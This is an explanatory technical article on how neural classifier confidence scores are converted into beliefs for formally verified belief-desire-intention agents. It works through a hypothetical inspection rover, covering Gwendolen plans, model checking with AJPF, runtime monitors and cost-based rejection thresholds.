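# Turning neural classifier confidence into the beliefs of a verified agent

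## What the agent is told and what its proof covers

Autonomous systems, such as inspection robots, unmanned aircraft and driverless cars, are machines or programs that make their own decisions and act on them without direct human intervention. Most of them have to recognise things in camera images, and engineers generally use a neural network for this, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. Nobody can simply read the reasons for a particular output off those weights. Because this is a problem in a machine that moves near people, some designers use a neural network for perception and a separate program, made of explicit logical rules, to decide what to do. The rules are simple enough that a computer can check every way the program can run and so prove that its decisions meet a stated requirement.

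The neural network produces numbers, such as 0.79 for "person", while the decision program works with statements, such as "there is a person ahead", which it either holds or does not hold. A separate piece of software, the abstraction layer, turns the numbers into statements, and whoever writes it must choose how high a number must be for a statement to count as true. The proof starts from the resulting statements and does not cover that choice.

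### Beliefs, goals and plans

The decision program is usually a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are the information it holds about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. These terms come from philosophy but have a narrow technical sense here. A belief is an entry in a list, and the agent "believes" there is an obstacle when the list contains the entry `obstacle`. Nothing guarantees that the entry is true, and Louise Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems* describes an agent's beliefs as possibly incomplete and possibly incorrect.

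Plans connect beliefs and goals to actions. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives a simple example. If the agent has the goal of eating, believes it has money and does not believe it has food, it adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, adopts the goal of going home, eats, and adds the belief that it has eaten. In Gwendolen, a programming language for such agents, a plan has the form `trigger : guard <- body`. The trigger is an event, typically a new belief or goal. The guard lists what else must hold before the plan can run, and the body lists the steps.

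A real safety function can be as short as one plan. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built one for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear facilities:

`+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped`

When the belief `too_close` arrives, whatever else the agent believes, it sends the command to stop and then adds the belief `stopped`.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a fuller division of labour for a rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste. They confine neural networks to narrow jobs such as classifying images and leave the choice of the next waypoint to a BDI agent. In their worked example, the rover is travelling from waypoint A to waypoint B when the agent interprets sensor data as an obstacle, so it heads for C instead. The agent's belief and the rule against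 collisions can explain the change to an operator who asks. That explanation is only as reliable as the belief, and they suggest also showing the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle.

A similar rover, this one invented, will carry the examples from here on, and every number attached to it is illustrative. It patrols a waste store in which people sometimes work, and it must stop for them. Its agent has three plans:

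- on the belief "person", it stops;
- on the belief "no person", it drives on;
- on the belief "unknown", it slows and looks again.

"Unknown" is a belief that the agent explicitly holds, which differs from having no belief about people at all.

### From readings to beliefs

The abstraction layer can be very simple when the sensor measures a physical quantity. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes one for a satellite. The control system uses statements such as "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3", while the agent needs only to know whether a thruster is broken. The abstraction layer therefore adds the belief that a thruster is broken when the pressure in its output fuel line drops below 1, and removes it when the pressure rises above 1. The robot of Benjumea and colleagues carries a LiDAR, which measures distance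 with laser light. If the smallest distance in a scan is under 0.05 metres, the software adds `too_close`.

An engineer can check a distance with a ruler, but a neural classifier's output is a different kind of quantity that takes a little arithmetic to understand.

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number for each class, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. If there are K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the softmax score of class i is

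p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Suppose the rover's classifier has three classes and a camera image yields the logits 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0.

| Class | Logit z | exp(z) | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.786 |
| equipment | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.175 |
| empty floor | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.039 |
| sum | | 9.406 | 1.000 |

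"Person" has the highest score, 0.786, which is the classifier's confidence. The relevant score for the rover, though, is always the one for "person", even when another class scores higher. In this example, the abstraction layer asserts "person" when this score is 0.60 or more, "no person" when it is below 0.10, and "unknown" in between, with both thresholds serving as placeholders. On this image the agent receives "person", and the rover stops.

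Only the differences between logits affect the scores. Subtracting 10 from each logit in the table gives −8, −9.5 and −11 but leaves the scores unchanged, because the common factor cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. A softmax score therefore measures a class only relative to the others. If the classifier is shown a forklift, a cloud of steam or a blank frame, it still divides a total of 1 among person, equipment and empty floor, because the formula has no term for "none of these".

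The formula's outputs are positive and sum to 1, but that does not justify reading 0.786 as "a 79% chance that this is a person", as people often do. A classifier is calibrated when its scores match frequencies, so that 90% of the inputs it scores 0.9 are classified correctly. Its designers have to measure whether it is calibrated.

### Checking every combination

*Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, by Dennis and Fisher, describes formal verification as an attempt to show that a system satisfies a specification or, failing that, to produce an execution that violates it. Model checking does this by testing a logical property against every possible execution. Many model checkers work on a simplified model of the program, so an error in the model can hide an error in the code. Program model checking checks the program itself. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) does this for Gwendolen agents by running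 them on a modified Java virtual machine. When the running program makes a random choice, AJPF explores one outcome, then goes back and explores the other.

The checker runs without a real camera or waste store, so engineers write a stand-in for the outside world, called the verification environment, which supplies the agent's beliefs. In its simplest form, the environment chooses these beliefs at random. AJPF follows both outcomes of every random choice, so it checks the agent under every combination of beliefs.

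Dennis illustrates the method with an agent that has two plans. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops; if it believes there is a path, it follows the path. The property to check is that the agent will try to stop if it believes there is an obstacle. The agent can hold both beliefs, only one of them, or neither, and what it does in each of these four cases depends on which plan takes priority.

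| Beliefs the agent receives | Obstacle plan has priority | Path plan has priority |
|---|---|---|
| neither | no command | no command |
| obstacle | stop | stop |
| path | follow path | follow path |
| obstacle and path | stop | follow path |

The right-hand column contains one error, in the last row, where the agent believes there is an obstacle but keeps driving along the path. A programmer who tested the obstacle plan and the path plan separately would see both work. Dennis reports that the method typically finds errors of this kind, where several things happen at once and the priorities are wrong.

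The satellite work supports her claim with code that was not written for that purpose. Dennis and colleagues had tested their satellite agent in simulation and on a physical test rig before they model checked it. Model checking still found cases that the plans did not handle, such as news of a newly broken thruster arriving after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre, and the programmers added plans for them. Fisher and colleagues mention another bug from the satellite scenario, in which a request to move elsewhere, arriving while the satellite was recovering from a broken fuel line, could leave it trying to reach two places at once. Such thorough checking can be slow, and one property of a single satellite agent, with thruster failures allowed, required 16,609 states and nearly 80 minutes on a laptop.

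The table needs only four rows because the agent receives binary alerts. It would have needed far more if the agent had reasoned about fuel pressure directly. Dennis remarks that an agent rarely, if ever, bases its choices on exact sensor values. It may act when a value reaches a threshold, but it relies on other parts of the system to alert it, and these alerts are typically binary. The agent therefore cannot distinguish cases that the abstraction layer has merged. With the rover's placeholder thresholds, person scores of 0.61 and 0.99 reach the agent as the same belief, so it treats them identically.

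### What the theorem says about the world

The property that Benjumea and colleagues proved of their stopping agent is, in logical notation,

□ (B too_close → ◇ B stopped)

where □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and B means "the agent believes". In words: whenever the belief `too_close` is in the agent's list, the belief `stopped` will be there too, either then or at some later point.

This statement links two beliefs, `too_close` and `stopped`. The plan itself adds `stopped` after sending the stop command, so the belief records that the command was sent and is not direct evidence about the wheels. Benjumea and colleagues address part of this gap separately by modelling the software that relays velocity commands to the robot and proving that, once it receives a stop request, it sends on only zero velocity. The original requirement was that the robot stop "immediately", but the theorem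 uses "eventually" because AJPF cannot express time limits. The verification environment leaves out the LiDAR, so the proof does not cover how `too_close` gets into the list or whether it is there when it should be.

Theorems about verified agents, whose choices have passed a check of this kind, commonly have the form "if the agent believes X, it tries to do Y". Suppose the model checker has confirmed, for every combination of beliefs, that if the rover's agent believes "person", it tries to stop. A technician in dark overalls is now crouching beside a drum in the rover's path. The classifier produces the logits 0.2 for person, 2.9 for equipment and 0.4 for empty floor, and softmax turns them into scores of 0.06, 0.87 and 0.07. Since 0.06 is below 0.10, the abstraction layer asserts "no person". The agent runs the plan for that belief, and the rover drives into the technician.

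The theorem is still true. An "if … then" statement is false only when the first part holds and the second does not, and here the first part never held because the agent did not believe "person". The theorem would also be true of a rover with its lens cap on, provided the classifier never scored the darkness as a person. It also holds if the classifier mistakes a drum for a person, because the agent then believes "person" and stops as it should, leaving the rover stationary in front of the drum.

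The same logic can mislead whoever sets up the check. Benjumea and colleagues print an extract from their verification environment in which the code supplies the belief `stopped` at random but never supplies `too_close`. If the complete environment never supplied it either, the property would hold without the stopping plan ever having run. An assessor should ask to see at least one explored execution in which the triggering belief occurs.

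Dennis and colleagues themselves state that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". Fisher and colleagues divide the analysis of an autonomous system into two tasks, establishing that it makes only correct choices given what it believes, and establishing how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. Their article addresses the first, and they give two reasons for this restriction. First, nobody can model the real world precisely, so a proof about real outcomes would rest on assumptions hidden in the model. Second, we judge people in much the same way, and consider someone to have behaved safely if they took account of all the information they had and competently made the safest choice, even if things turned out badly. Verification can then distinguish a machine that knowingly chose a dangerous action from one that did so unknowingly.

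The first argument seems right, and it is a good reason to prove things about the agent alone. The second is better suited to assigning blame than to preventing accidents. Fisher and colleagues themselves observe that aircraft certification usually assumes a pilot will act safely "given appropriate information and capabilities". That condition matters, which is why pilots must pass an eyesight test to be licensed. A classifier's accuracy can also be tested, and far more often than a pilot's eyesight.

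Dennis and colleagues show what assumptions are needed to extend a proof about an agent's beliefs to the world. Their example is a robot searching a grid of nine squares for a person trapped after an earthquake. Model checking establishes that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. By adding three assumptions to this result, they use an automatic prover to derive that the robot really finds the person: the person stays put, the robot is in a square if and only if it believes it has reached that square, and the robot believes it sees a human if and only if it is in the same square as the human.

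The assumption about seeing is the one that a camera and a neural network make doubtful. For the rover, it would be that the agent believes "person" if and only if there is a person ahead. This rules out both missed people ("if") and false alarms ("only if"), and no classifier working on real images can be guaranteed to avoid either. A designer can hope to establish only how often each half fails, which depends first on which beliefs the abstraction layer can assert.

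## Choosing the possible beliefs and checking the agent against them

The agent cannot distinguish cases that the abstraction layer has merged, so the designer has to decide on the list of possible beliefs before choosing any threshold. The designer then has to check the agent against everything on that list, including the case where no belief arrives.

### Three ways to encode a score

The simplest encoding always asserts the class with the highest score. The agent receives exactly one belief per image and the beliefs never conflict, but the encoding ignores how far the top class leads the others. With three classes, a score just above one third can be enough for a class to be asserted.

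A more cautious encoding asserts the top class only when its score reaches a threshold, and otherwise adds no belief. The rover's own encoding uses only the person score and always asserts "person", "no person" or "unknown". The table shows the results of all three encodings on four images, using illustrative scores and a threshold of 0.60 for the cautious encoding.

| Image | Person | Equipment | Empty floor | Top class | Top class from 0.60 | Three-valued |
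|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| person in plain view | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.04 | person | person | person |
| person half behind a rack | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | equipment | nothing | unknown |
| cloud of steam | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | person | nothing | unknown |
| crouching technician | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.07 | equipment | equipment | no person |

The classifier's scores for the person behind the rack favor "equipment" by only 0.05, but under the top-class encoding the rover drives on as if the classifier had been certain. The other two encodings preserve the doubt, one by producing no belief and the other by producing a belief that records it. None of the three helps the crouching technician, because an encoding can pass on only the doubt present in the classifier's scores.

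"Adds nothing" also needs a definition, since the agent may still hold a belief from the previous image. In *Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017), the agent compares its beliefs with what the environment currently supplies and drops any perceived belief that is no longer there. Adding nothing for a new image therefore removes the belief left from the previous one.

EASS, a variant of Gwendolen for physical systems, splits the agent into an abstraction engine, which handles the numbers, and a reasoning engine, which makes the decisions. It does this because BDI agents could not process raw perceptions fast enough and became clogged with them, as Dennis (2024) explains in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*, the handbook for Gwendolen and its model checker. The two engines communicate through a set of shared beliefs, and a belief stays in the set until one of them removes it. In the manual's example,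 a car's abstraction engine adds `at_speed_limit` when the speed is above the limit and removes it when the speed is below. At exactly the limit, neither plan applies, so the shared beliefs stay as they were.

That is harmless for a speed limit. But if the rover worked this way and its abstraction layer asserted "no person" for one image and then nothing for the next, the rover would keep the belief "no person" and drive based on an outdated image.

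### Not believing, and believing the opposite

The most dangerous mistake with silence is in the agent's own code. Suppose the rover adopts the goal `step` after each image and chooses what to do with these two Gwendolen plans:

```
+!step [perform] : {B person}  <- stop;
+!step [perform] : {~B person} <- drive_on;
```

Under these plans, the rover stops if it believes there is a person and otherwise goes. But `~B person` means only that the agent does not believe "person", so the guard holds whenever that entry is missing from the list, whether the list contains "no person", contains "unknown" or is empty. With the person half behind the rack, the rover drives on under all three encodings. Adding "unknown" does not prevent this, because these plans do not use it.

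The underlying principle is the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever an agent cannot derive as false. artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption* contrasts it with the open-world assumption, under which the agent does not know everything and cannot draw conclusions from its ignorance. The closed-world assumption suits a railway timetable, since a train that is not listed does not run, but not a camera, which can miss things that are there.

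Some agent languages let the programmer choose between two kinds of negation. In Jason, a platform that runs an extended version of the BDI language AgentSpeak, `not` means that the agent does not believe a statement, while `~` means that the agent believes the statement is false (Williams, *Robotics and Autonomous Systems Lecture 19*). Gwendolen uses `~` for the weaker meaning, that the agent does not believe the statement.

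| Meaning | Jason | Gwendolen |
|---|---|---|
| the agent believes there is a person | `person` | `B person` |
| the agent does not believe there is a person | `not person` | `~B person` |
| the agent believes there is no person | `~person` | `B no_person` |
| the agent does not believe there is no person | `not ~person` | `~B no_person` |

Two of Williams's example plans show the difference. In one, a robot that notices a rock with a green patch goes to examine it, provided that `not battery_charge(low)`. In the other, it moves towards a location only if `~unsafe_path`. If the robot has no beliefs about its battery or the path, the first guard holds and the second fails, so it can follow the first plan but not the second.

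A Jason programmer could therefore repair the rover's driving plan by changing `not person` to `~person`. Someone who then moved to Gwendolen and saw `~B person` might well mistake it for the safe version. The `no_person` in the table's last column follows the Gwendolen tutorials, which use a separate predicate, such as `no_rubble`, to express an absence. The interpreter treats `person` and `no_person` as unrelated predicates, so the agent can believe both at once.

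The repaired Gwendolen plans are:

```
+!step [perform] : {B person} <- stop;
+!step [perform] : {B no_person, ~B person, ~B unknown} <- drive_on;
+!step [perform] : {True} <- slow, look_again;
```

Driving now requires a positive belief that nobody is there. By default, Gwendolen takes the first plan whose guard holds, so the last plan handles every case the others don't, including an empty list. An application can replace this selection rule, so the driving plan excludes "person" and "unknown" in its own guard rather than relying on plan order.

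A designer might instead trigger plans by the arrival of a belief, for example `+unknown : {True} <- slow`. This handles "unknown", but if no belief arrives, no plan starts and the wheels keep following the last command. When a new belief arrives and no plan applies to it, Gwendolen ignores the event, which is reasonable because most new beliefs need no response. Adding "unknown" to the abstraction layer without writing a plan for it therefore doesn't change how the rover moves.

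### Why a belief is missing

It would be tidy to treat every absence as "unknown", but absences have several causes, and thresholds deal with only some of them.

Thresholds work well when two classes have similar scores. If the classifier gives person 0.45 and equipment 0.46, for example, the person score lies between the rover's thresholds, so the abstraction layer asserts "unknown".

When an input is unlike anything in the training data, its scores may look doubtful, like those for the steam, but they may equally look confident. A threshold on the score cannot catch a confident mistake, so the image itself needs a separate test.

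The sensor may have failed. A blank or frozen camera still sends frames for the classifier to score, but a dead camera sends none, so there is no score. The abstraction layer therefore needs a clock so that it can assert "unknown" when no frame has arrived for, say, half a second.

A belief may also be missing because the agent has not finished processing the perception. In ordinary Gwendolen, a perception takes two turns of the reasoning cycle to become a belief. Dennis's manual describes a robot that has just picked up some rubble and has checked every square, but does not yet believe that it is holding anything. It looks for a plan too early and finds none that applies. The tutorial fixes this by adding an action that does nothing, which gives the agent time to process the perception. EASS shortens the delay by putting perceptions straight into the list of beliefs.

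The most awkward cause arises with object detectors. The rover's classifier scores the whole image, so every image has a person score, however small. An object detector instead returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. The list is empty both when a corridor is empty and when it contains a person the detector has missed.

No threshold on the returned scores can turn that second case into "unknown", because there is no score to compare. Engineers can often lower the detector's internal cut-off so that it reports weaker candidates, which will recover some missed people and add false alarms, but this doesn't help when a person produced no candidate. The abstraction layer must therefore treat all empty lists the same way. Treating them as "unknown" makes the rover move slowly through every empty corridor, while treating them as "no person" gives the agent a false belief that nobody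 is there each time the detector misses someone.

The tutorials contain that second reading in a single line:

```
+at(X, Y) : {~B rubble(X, Y)} <- +no_rubble(X, Y);
```

When the robot reaches a square and does not see rubble, it adds the belief that there is none. This is sound in the tutorial, because the simulated robot sees any rubble in its square. With a real detector, a single miss would make the robot believe that a square with rubble is clear. That belief would also be hard to remove, since it comes from the agent's own plan and the rule that drops outdated perceptions does not apply to it. A later version of the program stops searching once every candidate square has a `no_rubble` belief, so misses could end the search before the robot finds the rubble.

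The rover needs evidence from a source other than the detector to tell a missed person from an empty corridor. If the detector returns no box but a laser scanner reports a solid object two metres ahead where the map shows open floor, the abstraction layer has a good reason to assert "unknown". That reason is based on the disagreement between the two sensors and doesn't depend on the detector's scores.

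### When the beliefs contradict each other

Three bands on a single score cannot overlap, but overlaps can occur when a designer gives each class its own threshold. Designers usually have a good reason for doing this, such as wanting to assert "person" on weaker evidence than "equipment".

Suppose the abstraction layer asserts "person" when the person score is at least 0.30, and "no person" when the equipment score is at least 0.60. For an image of a technician standing in front of a large pump, the classifier outputs 0.33 for person, 0.64 for equipment and 0.03 for empty floor. Both rules apply, so the agent receives the contradictory beliefs "person" and "no person". The contradiction arises because the second rule treats evidence of equipment as evidence that nobody is there. If that rule asserted "equipment" instead, the two beliefs would be compatible, since the image contains both.

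Softmax makes it easy to see when this can happen. Two scores p_i and p_j can add up to at most 1, so classes i and j can both reach their thresholds t_i and t_j only if

t_i + t_j ≤ 1

Here 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90, so a clash is possible. If every threshold is above 0.5, no two classes can pass together. This guarantee doesn't hold for networks that give each class an independent score between 0 and 1, because those scores need not sum to 1. An image can then score 0.9 for two classes at once.

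Even exclusive rules can produce a brief contradiction if the beliefs are separate entries. To go from "no person" to "person" in EASS, the abstraction engine has to add one shared belief and remove another, in two separate actions. The scheduler that Dennis's manual recommends can switch to a different part of the system after every action, so the reasoning engine may run between the two. Both beliefs will then be present if the addition came first, and neither will be if the removal came first.

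A single predicate with a value, such as `person(yes)`, `person(no)` or `person(unknown)`, avoids the problem as long as the software replaces the value in one operation. The manual describes a method, `addUniquePercept`, that removes the old perception and adds the new one. Its author intended it for measurements such as the distance to the car in front, but it would work equally well for a three-valued belief.

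### Checking the agent against three values

Adding "unknown" changes what the agent can receive, so the designer must run the model checker again. An agent that either believes or does not believe each of n facts has 2ⁿ possible combinations of beliefs. If each fact can be true, false or unknown, it has 3ⁿ.

| Facts | Two values | Three values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 |

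These are the combinations at a single moment. The verification environment draws a new combination each time the agent acts, so two consecutive draws of four facts allow 256 sequences if each fact has two possible values and 6,561 if each has three. The checker saves some work by skipping states it has already visited, but the growth is still steep.

The number of belief combinations to check also depends on how the designer writes the environment. In the manual's example, the environment flips a virtual coin for each belief and either adds the belief or adds nothing. Using separate coins for `person`, `no_person` and `unknown` gives eight combinations for one fact and 4,096 for four. Choosing one of the three values at random gives only 81 combinations for four facts, but it leaves out cases where the agent has contradictory beliefs or none. For the rover, it seems worth adding "no belief"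 as a fourth value, even though this raises the total to 256, because a stalled abstraction layer is a realistic failure.

Choosing the properties takes as much thought as choosing the combinations. The obvious property is that the rover never drives on while it believes "person". The faulty pair of plans satisfies this property because its error occurs only when the rover lacks that belief. The following table shows which properties would have exposed the error.

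| Property | Faulty plans, doubt encoded as silence | Faulty plans, doubt encoded as "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| never drive on while believing "person" | holds | holds |
| while "unknown", never drive on | holds | fails |
| drive on only while believing "no person" | fails | fails |

The property about "unknown" holds in the silent encoding for a poor reason: the agent never receives that belief. The last property is the most useful, because it names the one condition under which driving is allowed and so covers every other case, including ones that the designer did not think of. Dennis describes an operator A in the checker's language for actions that the agent has taken, with which the property becomes

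□ (A drive_on → B no_person)

If A refers to the agent's latest action and the environment draws new beliefs after each action, the checker will report some correct actions as violations. For example, the rover may correctly drive on and only then receive the belief "unknown". The designer then has to inspect the reported run, or rephrase the property so that it concerns the beliefs the agent used to choose its action.

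A rover that never moves satisfies all three properties, so the list also needs a progress requirement. "If the rover believes 'unknown', it eventually drives on" is too strong, because the random environment can produce "unknown" forever, and so can a leaking steam pipe. A better requirement is that if "unknown" persists, the rover eventually calls an operator. The repaired plans fail this requirement because they let the rover slow down and look again forever, so the designer has to limit the number of looks.

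### Assumptions and a monitor to check them

Designers can shorten the check by excluding combinations of beliefs that they do not expect to occur. Dennis reports how much this shortened the check for a cruise-control agent with four possible beliefs: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car is at its speed limit, that the driver is braking, and that the driver is accelerating. An unrestricted environment can supply any of the 16 subsets of these beliefs after any action. Dennis restricted the environment by assuming that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once. If these assumptions are read as rules about a single moment, 10 of the 16 subsets remain.

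| Environment | States | Time (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| unrestricted | 4,906 | 32:17 |
| with the two assumptions | 1,677 | 8:22 |

The restricted check needed about a third of the states and a quarter of the time. The property in both cases was

□ (B safe → □ ◇ (B safe ∨ B braking))

where ∨ means "or". In words: once the car has believed that it is safe, it will always come round again to believing either that it is safe or that it is braking. The opening condition is there because the agent's braking plan starts when the belief `safe` disappears. A car that never held the belief cannot lose it, and so never brakes. Dennis used the condition to exclude those runs from the property, which is legitimate for a demonstration. An assessor of a real car would want to know what happens if it starts up in an unsafe place.

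A proof that relies on assumptions guarantees its conclusion only if they hold, so Dennis checks them while the system is running. The assumptions are written as a trace expression, a formal description of which events may follow which. Software generates both the environment for the model checker and a runtime monitor from this description. The monitor tracks events as they occur and raises an error when it detects one that the description does not allow.

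Dennis showed why this matters by removing the agent's ability to override a driver who tried to accelerate when it was unsafe. The new program violated the property under unrestricted beliefs, but still passed with the assumptions in place. Dennis then ran it in a motorway simulation in which the "driver" could accelerate at any time, and the monitor detected the broken assumption. Dennis leaves open what the car should do at that point, but mentions logging the event, handing control to a person and entering a fail-safe mode. For the rover, stopping is the natural choice.

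Thresholds create another way for such assumptions to fail. Dennis's two assumptions are about drivers, but the agent receives beliefs, and these can break a rule that the driver has kept. Suppose a classifier supplies `safe` when its score is at least 0.60. The driver sees that the road is clear and accelerates, but low sun brings the score down to 0.57. The agent now believes that the driver is accelerating and does not believe that it is safe. The assumption excluded this combination, so nobody has checked what the agent does with it. A delay can break the assumption about the pedals in the same way. If the driver's foot moves from the brake to the accelerator and the abstraction layer removes `driver_brakes` a fraction of a second late, the agent believes that the driver is pressing both.

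An assumption about the world therefore carries over to the agent's beliefs only if the abstraction layer preserves it. The rover can never believe both "person" and "no person", because it divides one score into three bands and the score can fall in only one of them. Thresholds of 0.30 and 0.60 on separate classes don't guarantee this, since both classes can pass their thresholds at once.

The monitor would catch a contradictory pair of beliefs, but it would not detect the crouching technician, because "no person" is permissible on its own and the monitor has no other information about who is in the corridor.

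### What published agents do

Little published work shows how to take this step with a learned classifier. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers on BDI or similar agents that use machine learning. Only eight dealt with sensing, mostly to identify objects. Seven dealt with belief revision, which restores consistency when new information conflicts with old, but most of these converted outputs into beliefs without resolving conflicts. Half of the 98 papers used large language models, and many of those agents keep their beliefs as ordinary text, which is much harder to check exhaustively than a short list of predicates.

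The survey describes an agent with explicit beliefs, by de Mello and colleagues (2024), in which a neural network's output becomes a belief that determines which plans can run. A careless guard does the most harm in this arrangement. Montagna and colleagues (2021) were more cautious. Their decision tree, a learned sequence of simple tests, suggested actions to a Jason agent as beliefs, and the agent could follow the suggestion or fall back on rules written by experts.

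Agiollo and Omicini say that converting uncertain outputs into reliable beliefs is non-trivial and note that neural networks can be overconfident. They propose that agents hold probabilities, or use paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not make every other statement provable. Either would keep information that a three-valued belief loses. However, a model checker cannot check every probability between 0 and 1, so verifying an agent that holds probabilities would require dividing the range into bands again.

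Dowdeswell, Sinha and colleagues (2020) built an agent with three-valued beliefs (true, false or undetermined) that uses no machine learning. The agent, described in *Employing Agent Beliefs during Fault Diagnosis for IEC 61499 Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, looks for faults in industrial control software, with a building's heating and ventilation as the example. It feeds test values into one component at a time, compares the results with the expected ones, and sets the belief about that component to true if every test passes.

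The agent usually cannot test the temperature sensor directly, so its belief about the sensor starts as undetermined. If every other component passes its tests, the agent reports that the sensor may be at fault. Dowdeswell and colleagues apply this rule to any belief the agent cannot verify. The agent reports such a belief as a possible fault, with a lower implied probability, and never treats "undetermined" as a pass.

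Their experiments also show that a third value does not prevent mistakes about the other two. They altered a component that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius so that it sometimes gave random readings between 70 and 80°F. In some sessions the fault did not appear during the tests, and the agent missed it. The system identified an intermittent fault only by comparing several sessions.

A maintenance engineer can be given a report of everything undetermined, because reading one more line takes little time. The rover, however, slows down for every "unknown", and every wrong "no person" endangers someone, so the width of the band between its thresholds depends on how serious the delay is compared with the danger.

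## Setting thresholds from the costs of wrong beliefs

The rover's thresholds of 0.60 and 0.10 were placeholders. To replace them, a designer can assign a numerical penalty to each mistake and to the delay that "unknown" causes, then work out which belief has the lowest expected penalty at each probability that someone is ahead. This method treats the person score as a true probability, so its thresholds will be wrong if the classifier is badly calibrated.

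### Chow's rule

The method comes from work on machines that read printed text. Such a machine can reject a doubtful character and leave it for a second scan or a human reader, which takes time but avoids a misreading. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) works out when rejection is worthwhile.

Suppose the most likely class for a character has probability m of being the right one. Let W_c be the cost of a correct reading, W_e the cost of an error and W_r the cost of a rejection. Accepting the class has an expected cost of m·W_c + (1 − m)·W_e, while rejecting the character costs W_r. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

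1 − m < t, where t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c)

and the machine should reject the character when m is below 1 − t. If an error costs 5, a rejection 0.5 and a correct reading nothing, then t is 0.1, and the machine should reject every character whose top probability is below 0.9.

Chow derived several properties of t. Each accepted character has a probability of error of at most t, so the error rate among accepted characters cannot exceed t. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least one half, so the machine never rejects anything if t is above one half. The threshold t is also the number of errors avoided per additional rejection. At t = 0.1, ten more rejections remove about one error, along with nine characters that the machine would have read correctly. As t falls, avoiding one more error takes more rejections.

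For a yes-or-no question, the rule needs only the probability p of "yes". *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the cost of an error to 1 and the cost of rejection, or abstaining, to c. The rule is then to answer "yes" when p is above 1 − c, answer "no" when p is below c, and abstain in between. If c is 0.2, the answer is "yes" whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. A classifier's scores can therefore be somewhat inaccurate without changing the decision, provided each one falls on the correct side of the thresholds.

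Chow's formula for t assumes that all errors cost the same. If the rover's designer set the cost of every wrong belief at 5 and the cost of "unknown" at 0.5, the abstraction layer would assert "no person" whenever p was below 0.1. The crouching technician has a person score of 0.06, so the rover would again drive on with the technician in its path.

### A separate cost for each mistake

The repair is to give a missed person a cost of c_miss, a needless stop a cost of c_stop, and "unknown" a cost of c_u. Correct beliefs cost nothing. If p is the probability of a person, the three beliefs have these expected costs:

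| Belief | Cost if a person is ahead | Cost if nobody is ahead | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no person" | c_miss | 0 | p·c_miss |
| "person" | 0 | c_stop | (1 − p)·c_stop |
| "unknown" | c_u | c_u | c_u |

"No person" has a lower expected cost than "unknown" when p·c_miss < c_u, which means p < c_u/c_miss. "Person" has a lower expected cost than "unknown" when (1 − p)·c_stop < c_u, which means p > 1 − c_u/c_stop. The abstraction layer should assert "unknown" when p is between these two values.

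There is a band between them only if the lower threshold really is below the upper one, that is, if c_u/c_miss + c_u/c_stop < 1. Rearranged, the condition is

c_u < (c_miss × c_stop) / (c_miss + c_stop)

The right-hand side is the expected cost at the point where "person" and "no person" have equal expected costs, which is the worst case when those are the only two beliefs available. Adding "unknown" is useful only if its cost is lower than this.

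For the rover, suppose a missed person costs 100, a needless stop 5 and slowing down 0.5. These costs are illustrative and have no unit, because only their ratios affect the thresholds. The lower threshold is 0.5/100 = 0.005 and the upper one is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. If slowing down cost more than 500/105, or about 4.76, the band between them would disappear. The abstraction layer would then assert "person" above a single threshold of 5/105, or about 0.048, and "no person" below it.

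The next table gives the expected costs for several person scores, including three from the images in the previous section.

| Person score | "no person" | "unknown" | "person" | Cheapest belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5.00 | no person |
| 0.06 (crouching technician) | 6.00 | 0.50 | 4.70 | unknown |
| 0.40 (person half behind a rack) | 40.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 | unknown |
| 0.79 (person in plain view) | 79.00 | 0.50 | 1.05 | unknown |
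| 0.97 | 97.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 | person |

The rover now slows down for the crouching technician, although it would still drive on if the classifier had given him a score of 0.001. It also slows down, rather than stopping, for the person in plain view. This is odd when someone is probably in the way, and it happens because "unknown" has the same cost whether or not anyone is there.

### The cost of the thresholds on test data

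Suppose the designer runs the abstraction layer with these thresholds on 10,000 labelled frames not used in training. This produces a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true state leads to each belief. Its numbers are illustrative.

| | "person" | "unknown" | "no person" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person ahead | 900 | 97 | 3 | 1,000 |
| nobody ahead | 45 | 855 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| total | 945 | 952 | 8,103 | 10,000 |

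In 9,048 frames, the abstraction layer asserts or denies that a person is present, a coverage of 90.5%. Of these beliefs, 48 are wrong, a selective risk of 0.53%. The error rate is much higher for "person" beliefs, where 45 of 945 are wrong (4.8%), than for "no person" beliefs, where 3 of 8,103 are wrong (0.04%).

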